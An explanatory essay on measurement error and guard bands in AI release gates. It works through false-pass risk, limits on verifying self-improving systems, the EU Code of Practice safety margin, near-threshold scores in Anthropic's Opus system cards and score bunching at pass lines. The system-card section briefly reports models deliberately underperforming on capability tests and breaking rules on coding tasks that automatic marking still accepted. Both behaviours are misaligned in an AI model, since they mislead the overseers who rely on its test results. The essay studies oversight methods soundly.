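The combined estimate has an error of about 1.4 points, and the chance that the true score is below 80 rises to about 48%. If the earlier evidence had put the candidate at 84, give or take 2, the chance would be under 2%. A developer who can choose the earlier evidence after seeing the score can therefore get almost any answer. Reporting both the 15% and the adjusted figure, with the evidence behind the adjustment, is safer.

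The standard error is also easy to understate. If the 400 questions are really 100 questions in four nearly identical wordings, the test gives little more information than 100 questions would. The standard error is then about 3.8 points, and the chance of a false pass is 30%.

The formula fails for perfect scores. Suppose the pass line is 99.5% and a candidate gets all 400 questions right. The estimated standard error is zero, so the ratio is infinite, which wrongly suggests certainty. A candidate with a true score of exactly 99.5% would get 400 out of 400 about 13% of the time (0.995⁴⁰⁰), and the test would need 598 questions to bring the chance of a perfect score below 5%. For pass lines close to 100%, which are common for safety requirements, the exact binomial probability should replace the ratio.

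### Guard bands

Measurement laboratories deal with this problem by setting an acceptance line stricter than the requirement itself. A result must clear the requirement by a margin, called a guard band, before the laboratory accepts the item. *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment* (2012), usually cited as JCGM 106:2012, explains the method. It comes from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which writes the international rules on measurement uncertainty.

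A one-sided 95% guard band is 1.645 standard errors wide. On 400 questions, a candidate with a true score of 80% has a standard error of 2 points, so the required score is 80 + 1.645 × 2 = 83.3%, or 334 correct answers instead of 320. The candidate with 82% therefore no longer passes. ILAC's guidelines list nearly the same rule, with a band of 0.83 times the "expanded uncertainty", which is normally twice the standard error.

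With a standard error of 2 points throughout, the guard band changes the chance of passing as follows:

| True score | Line at 80 | Line at 83.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | 16% | 0.4% |
| 80 | 50% | 5% |
| 82 | 84% | 26% |
| 84 | 98% | 64% |
| 86 | over 99% | 91% |

The band rejects almost every weak candidate, but it also rejects three quarters of the candidates at 82, which meet the requirement. Using more questions reduces these wrongful rejections. With 1,600 questions, the standard error is 1 point, the required score falls to 81.6%, and a candidate at 82 passes 64% of the time.

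JCGM 106 distinguishes the risk for one item, given its measured result, from the risk across everything a gate examines, which depends on the quality of the whole pool. In the equal mix of candidates at 78 and 82, the guard band cuts the weaker half's share of the passes from 16% to about 1.5%, but it also cuts the share of candidates released from 50% to 13%. A developer under pressure to release will notice that drop immediately and may respond with retries, which would undo much of the protection.

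### A simulated gate with a small error allowance

An error allowance protects a gate only if it is large enough. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) simulated a gate for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. The gate compared each candidate with the version it would replace rather than with a fixed pass line. Both versions ran on the same number of test cases, between 20 and 200, and the older version's true pass rate was 80% to 90%, depending on the type of case.

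A naive gate promoted a candidate if its observed pass rate was no more than 3 points below the older version's. It still promoted 29.3% to 41.8% of candidates that were truly 5 points worse.

The standard error explains this result. With 200 cases for each version, the difference between two pass rates has a standard error of about 3.6 points. A candidate that is truly 5 points worse will fall within the 3-point allowance if chance favors it by at least 2 points, or 0.55 standard errors, which happens about 29% of the time. Reducing this chance to 5% by testing alone would take about 1,800 cases for each version.

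Zeloni and colleagues also tested a gate that uses both sets of results to calculate the probability that the candidate is more than 3 points worse. The gate promotes the candidate if this probability is below a set limit, and otherwise blocks it or sends it to a human reviewer. With a limit of 40%, it promoted 22.2% to 35.1% of the worsened candidates, a modest improvement on the naive gate. With a limit of 50%, it promoted 29.8% to 43.9%, which is no improvement.

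The limits are the reason. Promoting a candidate whenever the risk is below 50% amounts to having no guard band. A limit of 40% is equivalent to a guard band of about a quarter of a standard error, while the 95% band in the previous example corresponds to a limit of 5%. A normal approximation, which reproduces the simulated results closely, shows what a 5% limit would do with 200 cases:

| Rule | Promoted if 5 points worse | Promoted if unchanged | Promoted if 5 points better |
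|---|---|---|---|
| Naive gate | 29% | 82% | over 99% |
| Limit of 40% | 22% | 76% | 99% |
| Limit of 5% (approximation) | 1% | 22% | 83% |

The strict limit works, but it holds back most of the harmless updates. Zeloni and colleagues also treat the two sets of results as independent, although both versions answer the same questions. This usually overstates the error and sends more candidates to review. They accept the extra reviews because an unnecessary review takes up a consultant's time, while a worsened version that passes can cause a failure in use. A question-by-question comparison would usually have a smaller error, and they plan to add one.

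### False passes over many cycles

A risk that seems tolerable in one cycle becomes large when a developer takes it repeatedly. If ten independent cycles each have a 15% chance of a false pass, as in the first example, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, and the expected number is 1.5.

If the cycles are not independent, the expected number of false passes is still 1.5, but they tend to occur together. For example, ten slight revisions of one model, all tested on the same questions, are likely to be all sound or all unsound.

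The 80% figure is also based on each cycle's score alone. The average of ten scores of about 82 has a standard error of only 0.6 points, so if the ten candidates are about equally good, their true scores are very unlikely to be below 80. A run of narrow passes on fresh questions can therefore be reassuring, but only if the record includes every attempt, because the average of the passing attempts alone is too high.

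Following the ratio over time also reveals a decline that a record of passes and failures hides. In this invented sequence, every candidate passes a test of 400 questions:

| Cycle | Score | Margin / standard error | Chance of a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 4.9 | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 86% | 3.5 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 84% | 2.2 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 82% | 1.0 | 15% |

A developer can set the guard band for a series of cycles instead of a single one. To keep the chance of any false pass in ten cycles below 5%, even if every candidate is just short of the line, the chance in each cycle must stay below about 0.5%. That requires a band of 2.57 standard errors and a score of 85.1%. With about 980 questions per cycle instead of 400, the required score could stay at 83.3%.

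### Self-improving systems

The same accumulation may put a limit on AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a gate that must accept or reject an endless series of proposed changes. At step n, the gate accepts an unsafe change with probability δₙ and a safe one with probability TPRₙ, the true positive rate. Scrivens sets two conditions:

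- Σ δₙ must be finite, which leaves some chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change.
- Σ TPRₙ must be infinite, so that useful changes never stop.

The main theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, the two conditions conflict for any gate that classifies changes by their measured features. The argument has three steps.

1. Safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features that the gate measures, so accepting any safe changes means accepting some unsafe ones.
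2. A standard inequality limits how far the two rates can separate: TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β. The constant C depends on the overlap, and β is less than 1.
3. If δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, β can be chosen so that the limits on TPRₙ also add up to a finite total. The gate then accepts only a finite number of improvements on average.

Scrivens acknowledges that the theorem does not cover error rates that shrink more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), although their sum is also finite. A second theorem covers these as well, by calculating the most that a gate can achieve in N steps if its false-acceptance rates add up to at most B:

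U = N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

Here Δ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the averages for safe and unsafe changes. For a million steps with B = 1 and Δ = 1, the total is about 87 accepted improvements, even if every step offers an improvement.

That figure rises to about 3,000 when Δ is 2 and about 226,000 when Δ is 4. A longer test can therefore raise the ceiling greatly, because it increases Δ. Candidates with true scores of 78 and 82 are 2 standard errors apart on a test of 400 questions and 4 apart on a test of 1,600.

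The theorem assumes that the overlap never falls towards zero, which rules out this solution. A gate that lengthens its test over time doesn't meet that assumption. Suppose it allows a false-pass rate of 5% in the first cycle, 5%/4 in the second, 5%/9 in the third and so on. These rates add up to about 8%, however many cycles follow. To keep the required score at 83.3%, the gate needs 400 questions in the first cycle and about 4,200 in the thousandth, a manageable increase. But the questions must be new and measure the right thing. If some unsafe changes don't affect the answers, adding questions won't reveal them, and the overlap that Scrivens assumes will remain.

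*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports experiments in which the overlap was extreme. The main test system was a small neural network with 240 parameters that steered a simulated robot around obstacles. Most of the gates were classifiers that tried to predict from a changed network's parameters whether it would be safe, without watching it steer. One classifier, trained once on 200 examples, had a false-acceptance rate that averaged 37% and summed to 183.6 over 500 steps. Another, which Scrivens retrained every 50 steps, had a total of only 13.5 but rejected everything after step 42.

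Scrivens tested eighteen classifiers on this system, and all of them failed the two conditions. In three further simulated environments, the averages for safe and unsafe changes differed by only 0.059 to 0.091 standard deviations, so the classifiers had very little information for telling them apart. They also failed on artificial data with separations of up to 2 standard deviations, but this was inevitable because none of them became stricter over time, and a constant error rate above zero always adds up to an infinite total.

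One comparison suggests that thorough testing reduces false acceptances. Three gates that observed only part of the robot's behaviour had total false-acceptance rates of 17 to 54. With the full safety check, two of the three had no false acceptances.

Scrivens recommends proving that changes are safe instead of classifying them. If a network is safe by a known margin and there is a limit on how much each small change can affect its behaviour, every sufficiently small change is also safe. A gate built on this principle accepted all 500 proposed changes in the robot experiment with no false acceptances. But these changes were about thirty times smaller than the ones in the classifier experiments, so the results are not directly comparable. The guarantee covers only the kind of safety that the proof defines.

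### Margin ratios in weapons assessment and manufacturing

Engineers in other fields also divide a margin by an uncertainty, but they don't all define the uncertainty the same way. The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, and its weapons laboratories assess the stockpile by a method called *quantification of margins and uncertainties*. For each critical stage of a detonation, they estimate the margin M between expected performance and the minimum the weapon needs, and divide it by the uncertainty U. They want M/U to be comfortably above 1.

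U is normally wider than one standard error. If it is the half-width of a 95% interval, M/U = 1 corresponds to a margin of 1.96 standard errors and a 2.5% chance of a false pass. The candidate with 82% would have an M/U of 0.53. The laboratories also include uncertainty about their computer models in U, some of it estimated by expert judgement. U therefore covers more sources of error than a standard error does, but M/U may not correspond to a definite probability.

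Manufacturers use the *process capability index*. For a product that must stay above a lower limit L, it is

Cpk = (μ − L) / (3σ)

where μ is the average of the items produced and σ their standard deviation. A common minimum is 1.33, which puts the average 4 standard deviations above the limit. If the items follow a normal distribution, about 3 in 100,000 then fall below it. The index describes how consistently a process produces good items, whereas the ratio of margin to standard error describes how well a test has measured one of them.

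The index is a quick check on a whole series of cycles, but it requires a complete record. The sixty invented cycles have a mean of 80.7 and a standard deviation of 3.6, which gives an index of 0.07. If the developer reported only the 43 passes, the index would be 0.37, about five times as high. The index also assumes that the process is stable, which would not be true if the developer repeatedly redesigned the candidates.

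### A precise test of the wrong thing

All these methods compare the margin only with the uncertainty included in the calculation, so they can't detect that a test measures the wrong thing. Suppose the questions are easier than the situations a system meets in use, so that a score of 82% corresponds to a true performance of 79%, which is below the line. With 40,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.19 points, the ratio rises above 10, and the guard band shrinks to 0.3 points. The candidate clears the guard band easily, so the longer test has made a false pass more likely.

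An unreliable marker can do similar damage. Zeloni and colleagues tested language models that judge whether an answer is supported by the documents it cites. Each judge marked the same 1,200 answers from 12 public datasets. Given one supported and one unsupported answer at random, gpt-4.1-nano scored the supported one higher about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A stronger model, gpt-4o, did so 78% of the time, ranging from 62% on legal contracts to 88% on a set of expert questions. The weaker judge's output was always correctly formatted and came with plausible explanations, so neither reading it nor calculating a standard error from its marks would have revealed the problem.

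Their remedy is to compare the judge with two human markers on at least 100 cases from the relevant field before its scores can influence a decision. A reviewer can also add a term for suspected bias. If the 82% might be off by about 2 points for reasons other than chance, the total error is √(1.92² + 2²) = 2.8 points, and the chance of a false pass rises from 15% to 24%. The 2-point figure is a judgement, and collecting more answers to the same test will not make it more accurate.

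### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's rules for advanced AI models include a safety margin that covers more than measurement error but has no fixed size. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) asks developers to define levels of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and to decide whether the risk from each model is acceptable. In making that decision, they must apply their criteria "incorporating a safety margin". Under Measure 4.1, the margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas:

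- "systemic risk sources", for example if a model becomes more capable after its assessment
- "systemic risk assessments", for example if the tests failed to bring out everything that the model can do
- "the effectiveness of safety and security mitigations", for example if users find ways around the safeguards

Sampling error would fall under the second area, but most of the examples are things a standard error doesn't capture. In this respect, the Code is closer to the weapons laboratories' U than to a guard band. But Measure 4.1 gives no number, unit or formula. The Code also lets developers express a risk estimate in words such as "moderate", and the distance between "moderate" and "critical" can't be divided by a standard error.

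A developer that follows the Code may release a model only if it has judged the risk acceptable. It must then give the European AI Office, which supervises these models, a report with "details of the safety margins incorporated" and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. A developer with a narrow margin could state in the report how much the model would have to improve to invalidate the decision.

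The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission published it on July 10, 2025, and has confirmed it as an adequate way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the margin. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's online edition of that chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*, its chairs say they wrote it for an expected 5 to 15 developers.

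The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", and the Act binds developers whether or not they sign the Code. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24.

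The Office may find the margins hard to compare. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that developers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and report biological risks, and that their methods, baselines and formats differ. As a common minimum, developers could report each score with its threshold, number of test items and standard error, and list separately any allowance for errors that the standard error leaves out.

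## Near-threshold results in the safety tests of AI models

Developers often publish a *system card* with a new AI model, describing its abilities and the results of its safety tests. Anthropic's cards for three versions of its Claude Opus model, from May 2025 to February 2026, give fixed thresholds for many tests of dangerous capability, and several scores came very close to them. The record is short, but readers can use it to calculate the margins and see what the company did as its models reached the thresholds.

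### Lines that a model must stay below

During this period, Anthropic matched its safeguards to a model's abilities through numbered *AI Safety Levels* (ASL). Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 explains that a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training obtain and use biological weapons, and ASL-4 safeguards if it could substantially help a state weapons programme. A separate threshold, later called AI R&D-4, covered models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. These models needed ASL-3 security and a written argument that the risk of their pursuing misaligned goals was acceptably low.

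No test measures these abilities directly, so Anthropic used substitutes, each with its own pass line. A score below the line helped to rule out the dangerous capability. A score above it meant that the model needed closer scrutiny but, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, did not automatically mean that the model had the capability. Some tests have two lines. On a pair of long virology tasks, a score under 50% counts towards ruling out ASL-3, one over 80% counts towards ruling it in, and anything in between needs more evaluation.

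Keeping the highest of several scores makes a test of dangerous capability harder to pass, whereas it helps a weak candidate pass a test of quality. Anthropic tested versions of each model from different points in training and used the highest scores, the cautious choice. Trials with human participants take too long to repeat for every version, so for Opus 4.6 the company ran them on an earlier version that it considered comparable.

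Scores can still be too low or too high. Models have sometimes scored low on purpose, so a score below a capability line does not prove that the model lacks the capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that recent models often broke the rules on two versions of a programming task, and that the automatic marking accepted their answers anyway.

### Margins in the three system cards

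The table uses four kinds of test:

- **Uplift trials** compare people who can use the model with people who have only the internet. *Uplift* is the first group's average score divided by the second's. Some trials also count *critical failures*, errors that would probably make the plan unworkable. More failures mean less danger, so the passing side is above the line.
- **The hard coding subset** consists of real software faults that would take an engineer more than an hour to fix. They come from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems.
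- **The research suite** gives a weighted average score on small machine-learning research tasks.
- **The staff survey** asks Anthropic employees whether the model could replace a junior researcher.

| Model and date | Test | Line | Score | Margin | Error given in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | Bioweapons uplift | 2.8× | 2.53× | 0.27 | ±13 points on each group's score |
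| | Hard coding subset | 21 of 42 | 16.6 | 4.4 | none |
| | Research suite | 0.6 | 0.355 | 0.245 | none |
| | Staff survey | half say yes | 0 of 4 | 2 people | none |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Virology uplift | 2× | 1.97× | 0.03 | none |
| | Virology critical failures | 4.5 of 18 | 5.8 | 1.3 | none |
| | Hard coding subset | 22.5 of 45 | 21 | 1.5 | none |
| | Research suite | 0.6 | 0.604 | −0.004 | none |
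| | Staff survey | half say yes | 0 of 18 | 9 people | none |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Virology critical failures | 1.8 of 18 | 6.6 | 4.8 | none |
| | Hard coding subset | 22.5 of 45 | 21.24 | 1.26 | none |
| | Research suite | 0.6 | 0.6124 | −0.0124 | none |
| | Staff survey | no fixed line | 5 of 16, later 0 | – | none |

We can estimate the missing standard error for the hard coding subset. With 45 problems and a score of 47%, it is at most about 7.4 points, or 3.3 problems. Anthropic bases the score on ten runs, which can lower the error but does not remove the part that comes from the choice of problems. The margins of 1.5 and 1.26 problems could therefore be less than half a standard error.

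### The error on Claude Opus 4's uplift

In the bioweapons trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group averaged 25%, and the group with a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards averaged 63%. Anthropic had concluded that an uplift of up to 2.8 times the control group's average would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 times or more would add significant risk. The 2.8 limit corresponds to a score of 70%, so the model passed by 7 percentage points.

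Both averages have an error of ±13 points, which the card's section on the trial does not define. It could be the spread between participants, a 95% interval or a standard error. The following steps give the chance of a false pass in each case.

1. Subtract 2.8 times the control score from the model group's score: 63 − 2.8 × 25 = −7. The true uplift is above 2.8 if the true value of this difference is positive.
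2. Find the standard error of the difference. If s is the standard error of each group's average, it is s × √(1 + 2.8²), or about 3.0 × s.
3. Divide 7 by that error and look up the probability in a normal distribution.

| If ±13 points is | Value of s | Chance that the true uplift is above 2.8 | 95% range for the uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| the standard deviation among 9 participants | 4.3 | 29% | 1.8 to 3.9 |
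| half the width of a 95% interval | 6.6 | 36% | 1.6 to 5.4 |
| the standard error of the average | 13 | 43% | 1.0 or more, with no upper limit |

The ranges are slightly too narrow because the normal distribution understates the error in such small groups. Even with these ranges, the trial could not show under any of the readings that the uplift was below 2.8. On the first reading, a 95% guard band would have required an uplift of about 1.95 or less.

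Anthropic judged the score too close to the line to rule out ASL-3, and released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had an uplift of 1.70, which would have cleared the guard band, and it stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic also had evidence from outside the trial. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of the virology tasks, above the 80% line, and outside experts found a substantially increased risk in some steps of acquiring a weapon.

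Google also relied on a further judgement when Gemini 3 Pro met its cybersecurity alert threshold, although that threshold has a different purpose from Anthropic's line.

### A virology line that moved

The virology trial for Opus 4.5 was a test for ASL-4. Experts with PhDs had to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic had set two warning signs in advance: an uplift above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18. People using Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 on average, with an uplift of 1.97 and 5.8 critical failures.

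The control group's average must have been about 0.339, so a score of 0.678 would have brought the uplift to 2. A difference of 0.01 in one group's average is very small for a trial of this kind. The uplift also depends on how the trial is run. Both groups had four days, compared with two in the earlier trial of Opus 4, and the control score rose from about 0.27 to 0.34.

Anthropic gives different figures for Opus 4.5 in the card for Opus 4.6: an average score of 0.61 and 5.6 critical failures. The section on the trial does not explain the change. The average score fell by about 0.06, six times its original distance from the pass line. If the control score stayed the same, the uplift would now be 1.8 instead of 1.97.

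The line for critical failures moved too, from 4.5 to 1.8. Anthropic says it changed the line after further analysis and consultation with experts, because the new figure better represents the difficulties of carrying out a protocol in a laboratory. In the previous card, it had warned that the old lines were very conservative, since even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, and that it might revise them. The section on the new trial no longer mentions an uplift of 2 as a line.

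Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures and would have passed under the old line as well as the new one. But the new line increased its margin from 2.1 failures to 4.8 without any change in the model. A chart of margins over time would therefore make the model look safer, when the main change was a more lenient line. A reviewer can avoid this by calculating each margin against both lines.

### From benchmarks to staff surveys

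Opus 4.5 narrowly crossed the line on the research suite and stayed just below it on the hard coding subset. Anthropic concluded that the model had roughly reached the benchmark lines for ruling out AI R&D-4, but not the threshold itself. It gave several reasons:

- The benchmarks consist of short, well-defined tasks, while a researcher must keep a project on course for weeks, investigate problems and work with colleagues.
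- None of the 18 employees in the survey thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher.
- The model had "just barely reached" the benchmark lines and had not greatly exceeded them.

The first reason is sound, because a test of short tasks can rule out a capability that requires them, but passing it does not show that a model has the other skills the capability requires. The third reason applies better to the research suite than to the company's other set of AI research tasks. On one task in that other set, Opus 4.5 made the training of a small language model 16.5 times faster, compared with a threshold of 4. On another, its best program ran 252 times faster than the original, compared with a threshold of 100.

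The survey result had a wide margin, but it measured opinions. Anthropic recruited the 18 participants mainly from the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool, and each spent over two hours trying the model on their own work. To pass, fewer than half of the participants had to say that the model would replace a junior researcher, and their median estimate of the productivity gain had to be below threefold. The median was twofold. The mean was 3.2-fold, which would have failed, but Anthropic had already chosen the median in the card for Opus 4.

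Even if the participants were a random sample, 0 yes answers out of 18 would be compatible with up to about 15% of such users answering yes. The participants also worked for the company whose release decision the survey would inform. But they knew the job and the model well, and few outsiders could have judged whether the model could do the job.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees, this time including people who were not heavy users, because heavy users' work might be unusually easy to automate. It also changed the question, asking whether the model, given better tools, was likely to become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic set no fixed line, but it expected a model past the threshold to receive many positive answers.

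Eleven participants thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it was already possible. Some of the five who answered positively seemed to have given inconsistent answers elsewhere, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company then reported the result as 0 of 16.

The follow-up may have corrected real misunderstandings, and Anthropic described it openly. But the card mentions no similar check on the eleven negative answers, some of which may also have been based on misunderstandings. Rechecking only the five positive answers could only lower the count, just as New York's re-marking of narrow failures could only raise the number of passes. The original 5 of 16 would still have been below the previous survey's threshold of half, but it is much less reassuring than 0 of 16.

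### Less weight on the line

By the time of Opus 4.6, most of the automated tests of AI research could no longer rule out the AI R&D-4 threshold, because the model's scores had crossed their cutoffs. Anthropic planned to discontinue them. It called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that near-future models could well cross it.

A model's score can depend heavily on the test setup. When asked to speed up a program, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold gain with the standard tools and a 427-fold gain with experimental ones. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold gain represents about 40 hours of expert work, so the choice of tools determined whether the model passed that mark.

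Anthropic had already made the AI R&D-4 threshold less important. In the card for Opus 4.5, it promised a *sabotage risk report* for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Such a report assesses whether a model might act against its developers or users and what would stop it, and is meant to satisfy the main extra requirement for a model past the threshold. Anthropic said this would let it follow its policy without difficult decisions about borderline models. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026.

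This commitment weakens the incentive to keep a score below the line, since the report is due whether or not the score crosses it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 went further by putting less weight on pass-or-fail lines in general. It describes its thresholds in words, which gives developers fewer fixed lines to aim for but also gives outsiders fewer margins to check.

### How many near passes gradual progress should produce

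A model that improves gradually is likely to come close to a line before crossing it, so some near passes are inevitable. Suppose the score rises by g points with each release, and a score counts as near if it is less than w points below the line. Then

expected number of near passes before crossing = w / g

For example, if w is 6 points and g is 4, a series of releases has either one or two near passes, depending on where it starts, and the average is 1.5. If g is 12, half of all series skip the near zone and the average is 0.5. If the number of near passes is well above w/g, this suggests that scores are staying below the line.

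For the hard coding subset, we can set w at one standard error, about 7.4 points. The score rose from 39.5% for Opus 4 to 46.7% for Opus 4.5, a gain of about 7 points, so we should expect one near pass. Opus 4.5 was that near pass, and we would then expect the next release to cross the line, but Opus 4.6 scored 47.2%, a second near pass.

But if g is the average gain over both steps, 3.8 points, the expected number of near passes is 1.9, so two is normal. The conclusion depends on whether the slow second step is part of the usual rate of progress or is itself the lingering. Anthropic also released Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 between the first two cards. Including them would make the average step smaller and might add near passes.

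Crossing this particular line would have changed little for the developer. It marks a checkpoint at which Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security, and both models already had that. A more likely explanation for the plateau is that the remaining problems are much harder than the others or have faulty marking. The other tests show why a reviewer should not pick out only the close results:

| Test | Line | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
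|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program (best run) | 100× | 73× | 252× | 190× (standard tools) |
| Speeding up language-model training | 4× | 3.0× | 16.5× | 34× |
| Improving a weaker model at a text task (best run) | 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Research suite | 0.6 | 0.355 | 0.604 | 0.6124 |
| Hard coding subset | 50% | 39.5% | 46.7% | 47.2% |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests) | 90% | 9% | 69% | 66% |

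On the first three tests, scores went from clearly short of the line to clearly past it, as expected from w/g when the steps are large. On the research suite, two consecutive scores were close to the line but on the failing side, where a developer trying to avoid scrutiny would not want them. These results do not fit a general effort to keep scores just below the lines.

The record is also far too small to rule out a response at one line. Suppose w/g is 0.5 for every line, so half the lines should produce a near pass without lingering. If lingering raises that share to three quarters, an analyst would need about 23 independent lines for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. The table has six lines, and they are not independent because the same three models took all the tests. Most of the lines also have no stated error, so the choice of w is partly a guess. On the virology trial,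 for example, the uplift rose from 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. A near zone of 0.1 contains one of these scores and a zone of 0.2 contains two, while w/g is about 0.3 and 0.6 respectively.

### Repeated cycles in the SAHOO study

An experiment can run many cycles quickly, whereas commercial releases are usually months apart. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, revise its own answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles. The tasks were split equally between programming, mathematics and answering questions truthfully. They tested whether the answers could improve without drifting too far from the model's original behaviour.

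They measured drift with an index that combines four kinds of change:

drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution of outputs + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

Lower scores on the drift index are better, and the limit was 0.44. The researchers compared the index with human judgements on a small calibration set and chose the limit that best identified substantial drift. A run was supposed to stop if drift exceeded the limit, if quality had hardly changed for three cycles, or if one of several other conditions applied.

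The mean drift was 0.335, which is 0.105 below the limit, with a standard deviation of 0.120. With 189 tasks, the standard error of the mean is only about 0.009, so the average clearly passes. Individual tasks are less secure. If their values followed a normal distribution, about 19% would exceed the limit. Another 5%, or about ten tasks, would pass by less than one standard error, based on the study's average 95% interval of ±0.042 for a single task. A normal distribution would therefore be enough to explain about ten near passes.

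The stopping rule could also create a cluster at the limit. If the record keeps the value that stopped each run, some scores will collect just past 0.44. If it keeps the last acceptable value, they may collect just below. A reviewer cannot detect either pattern from a mean and a standard deviation, and would need each task's final drift and its reason for stopping.

The drift curves also show a limitation of the w/g calculation, which assumes steady movement towards the line. Sahoo and colleagues found that drift rose early and levelled off after three to five cycles, at about 0.38 to 0.40 on the truthfulness tasks. Drift that stays at that level can produce a narrow pass in every later cycle without anyone trying to keep it below the limit.

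The study's figures for *convergence*, meaning that a task's quality stopped changing before the last cycle, are inconsistent. The text gives the convergence rate as 27.5% but the count as 173 of 189 tasks, which is 91.5%. A figure caption matches the lower rate, with 72.5% of tasks not converging, while the results table gives a rate of 91.0%. The study also reports 3,780 cycles in total, exactly 20 for each of the 189 tasks, as if no run had stopped early, although the average task reportedly converged after eight or nine cycles. It is therefore unclear how often the stopping rules took effect, including the rule that should have ended a run at the drift limit.

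## What bunching shows about the design of a threshold

Developers have a reason to raise a score to the pass line when passing is worth more to them than the effort it takes. Suppose each point takes 1 unit of effort and passing is worth 5 units. With the line at 80, a developer would raise a candidate from 77, which takes 3 units, but not from 74, which takes 6. Any score less than 5 points short is therefore worth raising to the line, and no score is worth raising past it. If passing is worth only 2.5 units, only scores less than 2.5 points short are worth raising. If the line moves to 85, the scores worth raising are those between 80 and 85, and they bunch at 85.

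The width of the gap below the line depends on the value of passing relative to the effort needed to gain a point. In the sixty invented cycles, the gap is about 2 points wide, which suggests that passing is worth roughly the effort of gaining two points. A small reward for passing would leave the same gap as a large one if points were proportionally easier to gain. A reader can't tell from the gap whether 80 is the right place for the line.

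The same calculation applies to real improvement and faking. Suppose real improvement costs 2.5 units per point and faking costs 1. The developer then fakes the scores, lifting candidates from as low as 75 to the pass line of 80. If inspections raise the cost of faking to 4 units per point, the developer improves its candidates instead, but only those within 2 points of the line. Scores still bunch at 80, but the passes are now genuine.

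Measurement error weakens the incentive for anyone who must act before the test. With a standard error of 2 points, one more point of true quality raises the chance of passing by at most 20 percentage points. That increase is worth about 1 unit, barely enough to justify the extra point. Someone who acts after seeing the score doesn't face this uncertainty. A very sharp pile-up on a noisy test therefore suggests that people knew the score before they altered it, retried or stopped.

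*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) calls conduct just inside a legal limit *boundary compliance*. It hypothesizes that when regulators move a limit after seeing firms cluster there, the firms may search around the new limit instead of returning to safer conduct. It also predicts that more precise measurement will increase the clustering in recorded values even if conduct stays the same, because measurement error blurs the clustering.

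If bunching moves when the pass line moves, it shows that people respond to the line, but not which part of the design they respond to. Researchers can find that out when one feature changes while the pass line stays the same, as happened in New York's exam reform.

### Five design faults and what it costs to fix them

**A large jump in consequences.** If the size of the reward causes the bunching, the bunch should be larger at lines where more depends on passing, as it was at the higher of the two Danish tax cutoffs. One remedy is to divide the reward, so that a developer might get a restricted release at 78 and a full release at 82, each worth 2.5 units. If scores are spread evenly, as many candidates move as before, but they move 1.25 points on average instead of 2.5. If the reward rises smoothly by half a unit per point, nobody moves, because gaining each point still takes 1 unit. However,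 somebody must supervise the restricted stage, and some releases cannot be divided. Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot take them back.

If bunching happens because developers know the line in advance, it should appear only after the line becomes public. A regulator could prevent it by drawing the line at random after the candidates are finished, but the range must be wide. If the line may fall anywhere from 75 to 85, each extra point raises the chance of passing by 10 percentage points, which is worth half a unit, too little for developers to pursue. If the range is only 78 to 82, each point adds 25 percentage points, worth 1.25 units, so developers raise their scores to 82 and the bunch forms there.

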